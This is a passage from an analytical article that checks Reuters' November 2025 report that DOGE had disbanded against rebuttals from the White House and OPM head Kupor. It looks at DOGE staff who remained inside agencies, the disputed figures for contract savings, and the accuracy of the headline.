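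"Disbanded" is harder to defend, because it suggests a formal closure. Trump's order was still in force, and Sanders found no official notice of a dissolution. Global Government Forum's *DOGE 'deeply engaged in US government transformation' despite reports of closure* (2025) reports that a DOGE spokesperson contradicted Reuters on 2 December, saying that the temporary organisation still existed within the US DOGE Service. That could be true even if only two people remained in it. It would have been easier for Rozen to defend writing that DOGE had stopped operating centrally but still formally existed.

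The US DOGE Service correctly said that it still existed, but that didn't refute the report that DOGE had disbanded, because the service was mostly the old technology team under a new name. By April 2026 it had about 90 employees and was hiring. Asked whether job and contract cuts were still part of its mission, Chase Ausley, one of its directors, told FedScoop that it was "really just focused on driving technology strategies."

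The temporary organisation legally ended on 4 July 2026. Two days before, Bogardus and Waldman reported that the White House would not say whether DOGE had already shut down, and that DOGE had not updated its savings page since 1 January. In its last post, on 4 July, DOGE announced that its "formal mission" had ended, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). This supports the government's position that the organisation legally lasted its full term, but it is little evidence of how much of DOGE remained the previous November.

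### DOGE's people inside the agencies

Federal employees had good reason to doubt that DOGE was gone. In *DOGE isn't dead* (Rogelberg, 2025), published by Fortune on 12 December, an employee of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said DOGE had become "a shell company" as its people moved into the oversight of individual agencies. He compared announcing its end to removing a book's dust jacket and claiming to have got rid of the book. He confirmed that the IRS had been giving staff coding tests, which Wired had traced to Sam Corcos, a DOGE operative and the Treasury's chief information officer. The employee suspected the tests were another way to weed people out. Someone at the National Institutes of Health told Fortune that the health department still had plenty of DOGE people, now as its own employees.

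Later reporting supports the two anonymous employees, though they could not speak for the whole government. A Washington Post analysis in July 2026 found that nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). The administration told a court that every DOGE member had left the Social Security Administration, but the plaintiffs pointed to the agency's chief information officer, Michael Russo, who had earlier identified himself as DOGE. However, Bogardus and Waldman found that DOGE officials had left the Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department.

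None of this refutes the Reuters article, which itself reported that former DOGE staff held senior jobs. Its opening sentence is easier to criticize, because Rozen wrote that the disbanding was "ending an initiative". A reader who stopped there could easily have concluded that the cuts were over too.

The 78 contracts are weak evidence that a central DOGE was still at work. Phillips (2025) notes in *DOGE Refutes Report That It 'Doesn't Exist' Anymore* that DOGE's earlier post said federal agencies had terminated the contracts. If the central operation had dispersed, one would expect roughly this, with agencies making the cuts and a DOGE account announcing them. The White House's numbers are also odd, because DOGE had put the savings from 78 contracts at $335 million, while the White House gave the same number of contracts alongside $475 million. The extra money may come from DOGE's post of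 28 November, which the White House also cites, but then the number of contracts should probably have risen too.

Rozen reported that OPM had absorbed many of DOGE's functions, but an OPM spokesperson told Defense One that the agency had "not taken on new responsibilities". Kupor's post gives Rozen some support, since he wrote that OPM would help make DOGE's changes permanent. However, OPM could continue DOGE's policies without taking over its work, and outsiders cannot tell which Reuters had found unless they see the documents.

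### Kupor's quotes

Kupor did not deny making either statement Reuters quoted. Schneid wrote that Kupor took issue with the story "without challenging any of its facts", and the Washington Examiner's *DOGE closes eight months early, but principles remain 'alive and well'* noted that he had not denied the closure. His correction also repeats the point of his second quote, that DOGE had no central leadership.

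His complaint about the headline has more merit. "Doesn't exist" is much stronger than "is no longer a centralized entity", and Reuters put only the stronger phrase in the headline. Anyone who read the article would have seen the qualification two paragraphs later, but many people read only headlines. On the available evidence, Reuters quoted him accurately, though neither side appears to have published the full exchange, so it is impossible to judge whether Reuters cut something important between the two remarks.

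The White House's label is a much more serious charge than Kupor's, because a lie is a statement the speaker knows to be false. Rozen had Kupor, the head of the government's personnel agency, on the record, and the White House entry does not mention him. Reuters later used more careful wording. In her January 2026 story on the federal workforce, Rozen wrote that DOGE "no longer exists as a centralized entity", attributed this to Kupor, and did not use the word "disbanded".
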